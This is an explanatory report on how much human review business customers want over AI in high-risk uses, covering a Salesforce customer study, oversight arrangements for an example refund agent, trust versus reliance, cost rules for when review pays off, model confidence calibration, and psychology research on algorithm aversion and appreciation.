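# Human involvement in high-risk uses of AI: what business customers expect and how far they trust the technology

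## What "a human in the loop" means and the customer study behind the claim

A human in the loop is a person who reviews or approves what an automated system produces before it takes effect. Engineers first used the phrase in military, nuclear and aviation settings to describe an operator's ability to step in and prevent a disaster. Software companies now use it for people who check the work of artificial intelligence (AI). The check matters most in high-risk uses, such as reading medical scans or deciding who gets a loan, where an error could do serious harm to health, money, rights or reputation.

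An early source for the claim that business customers want such a check is a study by Salesforce, an American company that sells software for sales, marketing and customer service. Its researchers went to Dreamforce, the company's annual conference, and collected more than 1,000 ideas for using generative AI (systems that write text or make images on request). They also held in-depth conversations with 30 people who buy, administer or use Salesforce's products. Salesforce published the results in *Building Trust in AI Needs a Human Touch*.

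Every participant said they were not ready to trust generative AI fully without a person in charge. For nearly all use cases, participants thought people should be closely involved at least at first, while trust built. Of 90 use cases from one research session, only two suited full autonomy, where the AI decides and acts without human review of individual cases. Some of this caution came from experience, as nearly all participants described times when they had trusted generative AI and it had let them down. They also worried about not knowing where its data came from and about how hard it was to write a good prompt (the instruction a user types).

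Participants would accept only a limited amount of checking, however. The time the tools would save attracted them most, and they warned that they might abandon a tool that didn't save time. Salesforce concluded that products should usually flag a risk and let the user decide, rather than block the action. Fortune (2024) described two features of this kind. In one, the AI proposes groups of people to receive a marketing email and a person chooses among them. In the other, a warning appears when a model uses postal codes, which often correlate with race or income.

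Salesforce's account is undated but probably comes from the last months of 2023. Salesforce (2023) made its Dreamforce product announcement on 12 September, the company promises more guidance "in the new year" in the account, and a company post from March 2024 links to the account.

### How much weight the study can bear

The two-in-90 figure is limited evidence because it comes from a single session, and Salesforce did not explain who judged the use cases or which two passed. It gave no comparable count for the other 900 or more, so "nearly all" is the researchers' summary of what they heard rather than a reported percentage.

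The participants were also Salesforce's own customers, many of them at its own event, and the study asked them about an arrangement that Salesforce was already selling and, for some decisions, already requiring. Trust was the company's sales theme that year. Marc Benioff, the chief executive, told the audience that generative AI needed a "trust revolution", according to ITPro's *Dreamforce 2023* (2023). Futurum Group's *Managing the Challenges of Using the Contact Center Agent as the Human*, an analyst's note on the company's early strategy, describes a plan to calm distrust by having a person review any generated content before a customer saw it. Three weeks before the conference, Salesforce (2023) had announced rules on how customers may use its AI. The Decoder's *Salesforce makes it clear to customers that generative AI is not to* explains that a person must make the final decision wherever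 it could have legal or other major consequences, and must consider more than the AI's recommendation.

Salesforce's sponsorship is a reason to discount the study but probably not to dismiss it, because a company that sells AI has little to gain from exaggerating its customers' reluctance to let the AI run alone. A later Salesforce survey also found that consumers and business buyers generally preferred human expertise for complex, high-stakes tasks, though business buyers were more open to working with AI for efficiency. That survey was much larger, with 15,015 consumers and 1,570 business buyers according to CIO's *State of the AI-Connected Customer*, but it has the same sponsor and so is not independent confirmation.

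The study's age is the more serious limit. The tools participants had in mind mostly produced text, and a person who asks for a draft email already has it on the screen, so reading it before sending takes little effort. An AI agent, by contrast, is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or moving money. In March 2024, Salesforce wrote that its assistants would "someday" become agents. Fortune (2025) reported that by July 2025, AI agents under human management were resolving 85% of customer service queries. The study shows what customers wanted when the usual output was a draft, but not whether they would want the same check on thousands of completed actions a day.

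### When customers wanted more human involvement

Three kinds of task stood out. Compound tasks chain steps together ("do X, then do Y"), so an error in the first step can carry into the next. Large-scale tasks, such as defining a strategy for sales forecasts, leave much to judgement. For high-risk tasks, Salesforce gave the examples of emailing a high-value customer and diagnosing an illness. Business customers call a task high-risk whether it endangers an account or a life. Laws have their own definitions of high risk.

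Salesforce also listed eleven situations that can call for a bigger human role. It did not group them, so the reasons in this table are an interpretation.

| Reason for involving a person | Situations on Salesforce's list |
|---|---|
| The AI may lack facts it needs | The data source is unknown or users distrust it; the information is too recent to be in the data; the task depends on nuance or on knowledge that nobody has written down |
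| A mistake would spread or cost a lot | The output goes outside the company; the output is the finished product; the stakes are high, because of money, reach, harm to consumers, legal risk or social disapproval of using AI |
| The output stands in for a person or has to persuade one | The AI supplies someone's words, as in a script for a sales call; the output is personal, made to order or persuasive, as in a marketing campaign |
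| The user and the tool have a poor record together | The user is still learning to write prompts; the user has met errors before |
| There is less to gain | People already do the job well, and the tool is there to speed them up |

Some of these reasons can fade over time. A company can connect the AI to better data, users learn to write prompts, and a long run without errors can restore trust after a bad start. These reasons fit the participants' idea of an initial period of close involvement. High stakes do not fade in the same way, because a better system sends the wrong price list to 50,000 customers less often, but each such error does as much damage as before. The study therefore contains two demands, one for supervision during a trial and one for permanent supervision. Salesforce did not count how many use cases fell under each. A company deciding whether to withdraw its reviewers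 after six good months would need to know which demand applied to its use case.

### Four arrangements for one refund

In Salesforce's example of a human in the loop, a support employee asks the AI for a reply to a customer, reads it, adds feedback or context, and sends the revised version. A refund is a more revealing example because it involves a payment. Suppose a customer tells an online shop that an $80 kettle arrived cracked, and the shop's AI agent can look up orders and issue payments.

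With a human in the loop, the agent checks the order, looks at the photograph and proposes an $80 refund, which an employee then approves or rejects. Requiring a person's approval before an action is taken is called prior approval. It protects the shop only to the extent that the employee actually looks at the photograph.

With a human on the loop, the agent pays the $80 refund itself. A supervisor watches refunds appear on a screen and can halt the agent or try to reverse a payment. One supervisor can cover far more refunds this way, but the first wrong payments will usually have gone out before anyone notices a pattern. Johann Laux, who studies human oversight at the Oxford Internet Institute, explained the change from "in" to "on" in a February 2026 podcast. He said that once an AI system acts on its own recommendation, there may be no point at which a person sits inside the process, so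 designers place one above it.

Under exception review, a person checks only the cases that a rule selects. The shop might decide that an employee must see any refund over $200, any third claim from the same customer within a year, and any case that the agent itself marks as doubtful. The refund for the $80 kettle then goes through without review, while one for a $900 laptop waits for an employee. Errors that the rule doesn't select for go unreviewed. If the agent pays the right amount to the wrong customer, for example, the refund looks ordinary and nobody checks it. G2's *Bounded Autonomy*, a report on how companies expand their use of AI, calls this practice "exception-based human review".

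Under full autonomy, the agent decides every refund, including the kettle, the laptop and the suspicious third claim. The shop may still test the agent before launch and study monthly totals afterwards, but no person reviews individual refunds. The shop finds errors when a customer complains or the accounts do not balance.

Real systems mix these arrangements. Exception review itself combines prior approval for flagged cases with full autonomy for the rest. A shop that advertises "a human in the loop" might therefore mean that an employee approves every refund, or only one in fifty.

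### "Human at the helm"

Salesforce also used its own phrase, "human at the helm", whose meaning shifted within a few months. In the account of the study, it meant someone more deeply involved than an ordinary human in the loop, whom the designers had embedded "more thoughtfully and meaningfully" in the process. In March 2024 Paula Goldman, the company's chief ethical and humane use officer, used the phrase in *Trusted AI Needs a Human at the Helm* (2024) to describe people who steer the ship without always rowing. Goldman argued that people could not realistically take part in every AI interaction or review every output, so Salesforce would build controls over the whole system and direct people's attention to the items that most needed judgement.

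Goldman named three such controls. A tool for writing prompts shows a person the likely output while they compose an instruction that may guide millions of responses. An audit trail records what the AI produced, tracks how often users edit an output before using it, and raises an alert when they reject its output a certain number of times. Data controls determine what information people and AI models can access. In the refund case, the person at the helm would write the agent's refund instructions, restrict which customer records it can open, and investigate when complaints about its decisions increase.

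The phrase "a human at the helm" describes who is responsible for the system as a whole. A company can have one and require prior approval for every refund or for none, so a buyer still has to ask how individual cases are handled. Goldman's post linked to the customer study as support, but the study supports the idea only in part. Participants did want efficiency, and many accepted that close involvement might be temporary. However, they initially asked for more human contact with the output, and system-wide controls can reduce that contact.

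Salesforce's policy was stricter for high-risk uses. In February 2025 the company repeated that customers may not use its AI for them unless a human makes the final decision. The looser phrase also remained in use, and CXOTalk, an interview series, listed it among the topics for a September 2026 session with Goldman.

### Trust, reliance and the difference between them

The study's participants talked about trust, and nearly every later survey of AI in business covers it too. Researchers have long distinguished trusting something from using it. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". This willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the truster, and it holds whether or not the truster can monitor or control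 the other party. The paper is about people in organisations, but two of its points also apply to machines. Trust requires having something to lose, and it is more than predictability. An employee who knows exactly how a manager will punish bad news may withhold it for that reason.

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) extended the idea to technology. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is exposed to harm. Drawing on social psychology, Lee and See argue that beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and that intention may or may not lead to reliance. A person may trust a system and still not use it because of workload, self-confidence, lack of time or the effort of switching it on.

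The two definitions differ on whether trust is an attitude or a willingness, but they are fairly easy to combine for business uses of AI. Trust is the willingness to depend on a system whose errors could harm whoever depends on it. Reliance is acting on the system's output, with or without that willingness.

A company can rely heavily on a system it does not trust. Suppose the shop's manager thinks the agent makes too many mistakes to handle money alone, but the shop still sends it all 2,000 refund claims that arrive each week. Employees approve each proposal, no refund can exceed $100, and the shop can reverse a payment within a day. The shop's reliance is close to total because it acts on nearly everything the agent proposes. Its trust is low because the approvals, the cap and the reversals leave it little to lose. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who similarly works smoothly with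 a distrusted colleague because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. Without that threat, the cooperation may stop. They add that people may also cooperate because they have no alternative, as would be true of the shop if it had already dismissed the staff who used to handle refunds.

Usage figures are therefore poor evidence of trust, and managers who express distrust of AI in a survey may still use it.

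How much people trust a system matters less than whether their trust matches what it can do, which Lee and See call calibration. People can trust a system too much (overtrust) or too little (distrust), and both cause problems. As an example of overtrust, Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. As an example of distrust, they cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the possible benefit.

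Calibrated trust also has to be specific to the task. Suppose the refund agent is correct on 99 of 100 claims about cracked goods but on only 70 of 100 claims about parcels that never arrived. A manager who stops all checks after a good month of cracked-goods refunds has overtrusted the agent on missing parcels, while one who insists on checking everything uses staff time on cracked-goods claims to catch very few errors. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for trust that distinguishes between a system's functions in this way. A single survey question about whether a company "trusts AI" cannot measure it.

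People tend to trust an AI system more when they learn that there is a human in the loop, as Laux noted in the Oxford Internet Institute podcast, but that extra trust is misplaced if the human is not effective. If the shop's employees approve 2,000 refunds a week without opening the photographs, its customers and its manager will feel safer than they are.

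## When the stakes justify the cost of human review

An employee who examines every refund properly still costs the shop wages, and the shop can estimate when the losses that employee prevents exceed those wages.

### The expected-cost rule

The calculation uses four quantities: the probability p that the AI's output is wrong; the loss L that a wrong output causes; the catch rate c, which is the share of the AI's errors that a reviewer stops; and the cost r of one review, which is mostly staff time.

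A company that acts without review loses L in a fraction p of cases, so its average cost per case is pL. If review costs r per case and catches a fraction c of the errors, the average cost becomes r + (1 − c)pL. Review therefore saves money when the average loss it prevents per case, cpL, is greater than r.

Suppose the AI is wrong in 2% of cases and a reviewer catches 70% of its errors. Both numbers are illustrative.

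| | $20 refund | $80 refund | $50,000 contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without review (pL) | $0.40 | $1.60 | $1,000 |
| Expected loss that review prevents (cpL) | $0.28 | $1.12 | $700 |
| Cost of the review (r) | $1 | $1 | $25 |
| Net gain from review | −$0.72 | $0.12 | $675 |

The $20 refund is not worth a $1 check, because the check saves only 28 cents on average. At these rates, a $1 check pays for itself on any refund above about $71, so it is only just worth it for the $80 kettle. The contract is well worth a $25 check, since the AI would have to err less than once in 1,400 cases before the company saved money by dropping the check.

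### Costs outside the simple rule

Reviewers also reject good outputs. If a reviewer rejects a fraction f of good outputs, at a cost of G each, review pays only when cpL exceeds r + (1 − p)fG. In the kettle example, an employee who refuses 1% of valid claims, at $30 each in complaints and lost business, adds 29 cents to the cost of every review, which is more than the 12 cents the review was gaining.

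Human review also causes delay, which grows with the number of cases waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies systems that refer cases to human experts who already have a backlog and whose feedback comes late. Each extra case then holds up the ones behind it, so the cost per review, r, is not fixed.

L depends on whether the company can undo the mistake. If the shop can reverse nine out of ten wrong payments, the average loss on a wrong $20 refund falls to about $2. But it cannot take back a confidential price list once an agent has emailed it to a competitor. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to measure doubt in agents built on large language models, warns that agents' mistakes occur "early, confidently, and irreversibly". When an agent works through many steps, a check before the irreversible one can therefore be worth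 far more than a check of the finished job.

Averages also make a rare disaster look like a small regular expense. If one contract in 100,000 contains an error that would cost $20 million, the expected loss is only $200 per contract. But a company with $5 million in the bank would not survive that error, so it can sensibly spend more than $200 per contract on review, much as households pay more for fire insurance than they expect to claim.

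Finally, the rule treats each case separately, but software tends to repeat its mistakes. If 2% of 10,000 refunds go wrong for unrelated reasons, the shop makes about 200 scattered errors. But if the software misreads a single policy, the shop might make no errors for months and then thousands in a weekend.

*Explain Your Code* (2026) describes a programming course in which an AI system examined 247 students on their code and recorded grades without prior human review. Students filed 23 appeals over 461 graded results. Thirteen of the appeals came from one recurring error, which staff then corrected for every affected student. Running the system took a teaching assistant about 40 hours over the semester, while a human examiner would have needed about 146 hours for the examining alone. Checking afterwards suited this case because staff can change a grade. However, appeals are less likely to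 catch grades that are too high, since the students who receive them have little reason to complain.

When an error recurs, early reviews are more valuable than late ones because catching the error can prevent later repeats. This may justify checking a sample of $20 refunds, even though checking every one loses money.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to a person

The 2% error rate is an average over easy and hard cases. A company that can tell them apart can have people review only the hard ones.

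Engineers worked on this problem long before modern AI. Chow (1957), writing about machines that read characters, assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions to find the best design. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits Chow's 1970 paper with the cost-based version of the reject option, in which the machine estimates how likely its best answer is to be right and withholds it when that probability falls below a threshold. The threshold depends on how much an error costs compared with a rejection.

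*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents. Under its rule, an agent should pass a case to a person when the agent's probability of being right is below 1 minus the ratio of the review cost to the error cost. The formula assumes that the person always gets the case right. If the person can miss errors, the threshold becomes 1 − r/(cL), which is the expected-cost rule rearranged.

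For the $20 refund, the threshold is about 93%. If the agent is 98% likely to be right, the refund should go through. If it is only 85% likely to be right, an employee should review the refund, because a $1 review would prevent an expected loss of $2.10. For the $50,000 contract, the threshold is 99.93%, so nearly every contract goes to a person.

Reviewing only the refunds that the agent marks as doubtful can save a lot of money. If the agent handles 1,000 refunds of $20 and makes 20 errors, reviewing every refund costs $1,000 and prevents $280 of losses. If it marks 50 refunds as doubtful and 12 of the 20 errors are among them, reviewing those 50 costs $50 and prevents $168 of losses. The other eight errors go through, but looking for them would cost another $950.

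Chow's rule depends on the model's uncertainty and a fixed penalty for rejection, but not on whether the person would do better on that case. "Learning to defer" methods take this into account. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train two functions together: a classifier that predicts the answer, and a "rejector" that decides whether the classifier or the expert should answer. The training uses samples of the expert's past decisions, so the rejector can adapt to that expert's strengths and weaknesses.

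*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) shows that when the only aim is to get the answer right, the best rule is to defer whenever the person's chance of being right is higher than the model's confidence in its top answer. Suppose the shop's agent is 80% sure about a parcel that a customer says never arrived. Chow's rule, with a 93% threshold, would send the case to an employee. If the employee sees only the same courier record and would be right 70% of the time, deferring makes the decision worse. Deferring would help if the employee could telephone the courier and might then be right 95% of the time.

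### When the confidence score is wrong

Both methods depend on the model's confidence score. If the score is calibrated, 90% of the answers the model gives with 90% confidence are correct. An overconfident agent that reports 98% confidence when its true chance of being correct is 82% will process a $20 refund without review, although a $1 review would have prevented an expected loss of $2.52. Learning to defer can fail in the same way, because an inflated score makes the model look more accurate than the employee.

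Researchers have known about this weakness for decades. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju similarly prove that an agent's expected cost rises with the size of a systematic bias in either direction. Overconfident agents act too often, while underconfident agents send people cases the agents could have handled.

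They also tested eight models on decisions such as approving loans and moderating comments. In 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition, the model overestimated its own accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% against a true 78%, but only because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. It underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points in one loan condition and overestimated it by as much as 27 points in one moderation condition.

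Those were mostly small or older models, but stronger ones still have the problem. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering systems, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated under clean conditions and mildly overconfident when the audit buried the evidence. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Two models did better than the human tester, so good calibration is possible, but a buyer cannot infer it from a high accuracy score or a recent release date.

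A company can still use some inaccurate confidence scores. If an agent always reports 98% confidence but is right 82% of the time, the company can keep records and treat 98% as 82%. If the scores at least put cases in roughly the right order, it can review the lowest-scoring ones. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found that the scores had some of this ordering when ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimated its chances of solving open conjectures in geometry. About 71% of the time, a problem it solved had a higher score than one it failed, compared with 50% by chance. Scores like these can help a company choose cases for review, but many errors would still have high scores.

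Sometimes a model's stated confidence can't be used to rank its answers by how likely they are to be right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six frontier models to judge an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence either was unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. The task is unusual, and the same models may do better on refunds, but a shop would have to test that before using the score to choose which refunds an employee sees.

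Keeping the necessary records is difficult because the company mostly learns the right answer for cases that a person has examined. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* calls such feedback "selectively observed". If employees see only low-confidence refunds, nobody finds out how often the high-confidence ones are wrong. Sending employees a small random sample of those as well would let the company estimate the error rate.

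Teaching an agent to weigh the costs seems to be the easier part. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a small model to compare the expected cost of acting with that of escalating. It made the right choice almost every time when they told it how accurate its prediction was likely to be, but its score fell to about 84% without that information.

Errors also accumulate over long tasks. If an agent takes ten steps, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, the whole task succeeds only 82% of the time. Real steps are not independent, because each one builds on the agent's earlier output. Lin and colleagues show that, as a result, good calibration at every step does not guarantee good calibration for the whole task. In their experiments of up to 50 steps, agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a simple baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid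 overconfidence that appeared late in the run.

### How reliable models were in late 2026

By late 2026, the best models rarely failed a simple question on a single try, but they failed more often when they had to be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts came in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants.

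Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so failures are more common in it than in everyday use. These figures therefore do not estimate p for a business task. The gap between the two scores is the useful result, because a buyer who sees a correct answer in a demonstration may assume the system will handle the next similar case as well.

Tests closer to office work show lower consistency. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an 80-question data-analysis test in which a model earns credit for a question only if all five of its attempts are correct. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra earned credit on 62.5% of the questions, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the leading model on another test, which uses long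 professional documents, met every requirement on only 33.2% of tasks. These standards are demanding, and a missed requirement may be trivial, but someone has to check whether it is, and that check is part of the cost of review.

A model that declines to answer when it is unsure helps with exception review by flagging some doubtful cases that a guess would leave hidden among the good ones. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often models guess wrongly, using 3,000 factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, the others being partial answers and refusals. In the autumn of 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The most accurate model on the test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, guessed much more often. It answered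 68% of the questions correctly, but its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was only 46. That implies it gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions, or more than two-thirds of those it did not get right.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, so it can't be used directly as p in the expected-cost rule. Suppose two models each answer 68% of questions correctly. The first, with a hallucination rate of 50%, would give wrong answers to 16% of all questions. The second, with a rate of 4%, would give wrong answers to about 1% and leave about 31% incomplete or unanswered. The second model would leave more work for people, but far fewer errors would get past them.

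### Why the average can mislead a buyer

The rule depends on the error rate for the specific case, and a supplier's average may be a poor guide to it. Suppose an AI system handles 990 refunds of $20 with a 1% error rate and ten contracts of $50,000 with a 10% error rate. The average error rate is 1.1% and the average value at stake is about $520. Multiplying these averages across all 1,000 cases gives an expected loss of roughly $5,700. The true figure is about $50,200, almost nine times as much, because the system errs more often on the contracts, which are worth far more than the refunds.

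Real models are uneven in this way. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, so a shop whose agent judges photographs of cracked kettles has reason to worry about its error rate on them. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which tested seven models on software engineering tasks, found 14 tasks on which the two leading models differed by at least 40 points. Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead on eight and GPT-6 Astra on six. A buyer who chose the model with the better overall score could easily get the one that performs worse on the task they need done.

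A single error may also lose a buyer the contract with its largest client, while for the supplier it is one of many across all its customers. Even a system that is right 98% of the time has only a 36% chance of getting 50 cases in a row right, assuming its errors are independent.

### Which demands for review the rule explains

In high-risk uses, it is rational, given the costs, for even a buyer who thinks highly of the AI to want a person to check its work. The $25 review of the $50,000 contract would still be worthwhile if the reviewer caught only 10% of errors, since the expected saving would be $100. It would also be worthwhile if the AI erred once in 1,000 cases instead of once in 50, with an expected saving of $35. The buyer could safely drop the review only if they knew the error rate was below one in 1,400, which a short trial cannot establish.

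Participants in the Salesforce study wanted human review in nearly all uses, which is more than the rule justifies. The rule does explain part of their caution, because the drafts they had in mind in 2023 were cheap to check. If a draft is wrong 20% of the time and reading it costs ten cents, review saves money whenever an error would cost more than about 71 cents. With a 2% error rate and a $1 review, an error would have to cost more than about $71. As models improve and volumes grow, fewer tasks should therefore need individual approval, and eventually these should mainly be tasks that are costly, irreversible or unfamiliar.

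A buyer who still wants an employee to approve every $20 refund may doubt the 2% figure. Otherwise, the buyer is paying 72 cents per approval for something other than fewer errors.

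## Why people want control even over accurate systems

A buyer who accepts the error rate and still pays for every approval may want to be able to step in. Psychologists studied this wish well before language models existed, mostly using statistical formulas that predict a single number. Researchers can measure exactly how much more accurate such a formula is than a person, and therefore how much accuracy someone loses by refusing to use it.

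### What happens after people see mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments with 2,367 people in total. Three involved predicting how well real business school applicants later did, based on their admissions records. The other two involved predicting where individual US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. People's average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's for the applicants and 90% to 97% larger for the states.

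In four of the experiments, some participants saw the model's forecasts beside the true results before the paid round, some saw a person's, some saw both and some saw neither. They then chose whether the model or a person (usually themselves) would make the forecasts that set their bonus. In all four, participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Across the five experiments, the model was more accurate than the person for 83% of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts. Those who saw the model do better still generally chose it less often than participants who had never seen its forecasts, although in one of the smaller experiments that difference could have been due to chance.

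The effect varied considerably in size. In the first student experiment, the published statistics imply an association of about 0.38 between seeing both sets of results and rejecting the model, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). In the largest airline experiment, which had 1,036 participants and a model that far outperformed them, the association was only about 0.15.

Some loss of confidence in the model was justified. In that airline experiment, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six. People who had watched it work lowered their estimate to about 15. They also lowered their estimate of their own score from about 17 to 9, when the true figure was about two. They were right to think less of the model, but many then switched to a less accurate human forecaster.

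Dietvorst and colleagues called this reluctance algorithm aversion. Nearly all the business customers in the Salesforce study remembered being disappointed by generative AI, which put them in a similar position to the participants who had seen the model err.

### How a little control changes the choice

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same researchers, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), looked for a way to reduce the aversion. They asked participants to predict high-school students' percentile ranks on a maths test, and told them that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some participants had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and not using them at all, while others could adjust them within limits.

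| Experiment | Chose the model when they could not change it | Chose the model when they could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Maths test, 288 people in a laboratory | 32% | 76% (by up to 10 percentiles); 73% (overrule 10 of 20 forecasts) |
| Maths test, 816 people online | 47% | 71% (by up to 10 percentiles); 71% (up to 5); 68% (up to 2) |
| Airline passengers, 1,040 people online | 47% | 75% (by up to 5 ranks); 77% (overrule 10 of 20 forecasts) |

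The amount of control hardly affected whether people chose the model. Those who could adjust its forecasts by only two percentiles chose it almost as often as those who could adjust them by ten, although a change of two percentiles can do little to correct an error of 17.5. People with the two-percentile limit moved the forecasts by 1.33 percentiles on average. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people wanted some control over the outcome rather than a lot of it. In a further experiment, people who had been free to adjust the forecasts were more satisfied, thought better of the algorithm and were more willing to use it again.

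Participants who had some control also made better forecasts of the maths results, but only because more of them used the model, not because their corrections helped. Dietvorst and colleagues cite several older studies in which people's adjustments made an algorithm's forecasts worse. In the airline experiment, adjustments may have cancelled the benefit of wider use. The right to overrule ten forecasts raised acceptance of the model from 47% to 77%, but that group's forecasts were no more accurate than those of the group without that right. People who used the model changed the forecasts they could overrule by 4.17 ranks on average, nearly as much as the model's own average error of 4.3. Those in this group who turned the model down were also unusually poor forecasters.

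Human review can therefore make people more willing to use an AI system without making decisions more accurate. Whether it is worthwhile depends on what the company would do without it. Suppose the online shop's employees get 5% of refunds wrong when they decide alone, and the AI agent gets 2% wrong. Employees who can overrule the agent fix some of its errors but add others, leaving 3% wrong. The approval step then cuts errors from 5% to 3% if the manager would otherwise refuse to use the agent, but if the manager would have used it anyway, the step raises errors from 2% to 3% and adds wage costs.

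The shop might also get most of the same acceptance for much less money. If a manager could pick any 100 of the week's 2,000 refunds to review, at $1 each, the reviews would add five cents to the cost of the average refund, compared with a dollar if every refund were reviewed. But the participants in these experiments were students and online workers with at most a few dollars at stake, and a manager who has to answer for the shop's accounts may not be satisfied with so little control.

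### When people prefer the algorithm

People do not start out averse to algorithms. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) measured how far people move their estimates towards advice. Someone who guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 150 pounds, hears an estimate of 163 and changes the guess to 156.5 has moved 50% of the way. Everyone in an experiment received the same advice, and only the description of its source varied.

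When 202 people estimated a man's weight, they moved 45% of the way towards advice from an algorithm and 30% of the way towards advice from other people. The figures were 37% and 21% when 215 people predicted the chart positions of pop songs, and 38% and 26% when 286 people predicted how attractive a stranger would find a possible date. In the weight and dating experiments, the gap was a little over 0.4 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the dating experiment, and on average the researchers wrongly expected people to prefer the human advice.

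Participants in these experiments always had the final say, so each was a human in the loop. Someone can prefer an algorithm's advice and still want to decide whether to follow it. Logg and colleagues removed the final say in another experiment, in which 403 people did the airline task from the 2015 study without seeing any earlier results. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own estimate.

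The findings on algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation are more compatible than their names suggest. Most people are willing to use an algorithm before they see it fail, especially if the alternative is a stranger's judgement. They become less willing after seeing its errors, and they are more reluctant to give up their own judgement than someone else's.

Professional experience also affects how much people rely on advice. Logg and colleagues compared 301 online participants with 70 people who worked in US national security. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate than the online participants' when the advice came from an algorithm. A finance director choosing a system to check invoices probably has more in common with those professionals than with the online participants.

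Even people who prefer an algorithm may rely on it too little. In a final experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that the algorithm had combined 314 people's estimates, while the human advice came from one person. The best strategy was to adopt the algorithm's estimate, but participants moved their own estimates only about a third of the way towards it.

### Subjective tasks

*Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) summarises six experiments with more than 56,000 participants. People relied on algorithms more for tasks they saw as objective, which depend on measurable facts, than for subjective ones, which depend on opinion or intuition. In one experiment, Facebook advertisements offered dating or financial advice from either a human or an algorithm. For dating advice, 2.1% of viewers clicked when the adviser was human and 0.5% when it was an algorithm. For financial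 advice, the rates were 1.8% and 1.6%. A click shows interest rather than reliance, but these people were making a real choice and did not know they were in a study.

Logg's participants preferred the algorithm even on a question about romance, perhaps because they were predicting a stranger's taste rather than seeking help with their own love lives.

Describing a task as more objective can make people more willing to use an algorithm for it. According to Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020), more people clicked on an advertisement for a dating algorithm when it said that quantifiable data was the best way to choose a partner. In another of Castelo and colleagues' experiments, people predicted the value of a stock index with an algorithm's help. Their reliance score was 0.41 if they had read that prices follow numerical indicators and 0.22 if they had read that prices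 follow feelings. The gap almost disappeared when they also read that algorithms could compose music and recognise emotions. None of these descriptions made the algorithm more accurate, so a supplier could use the same method to win unwarranted trust in its product.

### Medical care

Patients often fear that a machine will treat them as an average case. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) call this fear uniqueness neglect. Their participants were less likely to use care from an AI provider than the same care from a human, and would pay less for it. Resistance was stronger among people who considered themselves more unusual. It disappeared when the researchers described the care as personalised, the patient was someone else, or the AI supported a doctor's decision instead of replacing it.

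Researchers have disputed how strong this preference is. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed three of the experiments, in which people compared two providers on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference. When an AI and a human were equally accurate, people preferred the human. When the AI was more accurate, they preferred the AI, with average ratings from 4.64 to 5.97. Accuracy had two to three times as large an effect as having an AI among the options.

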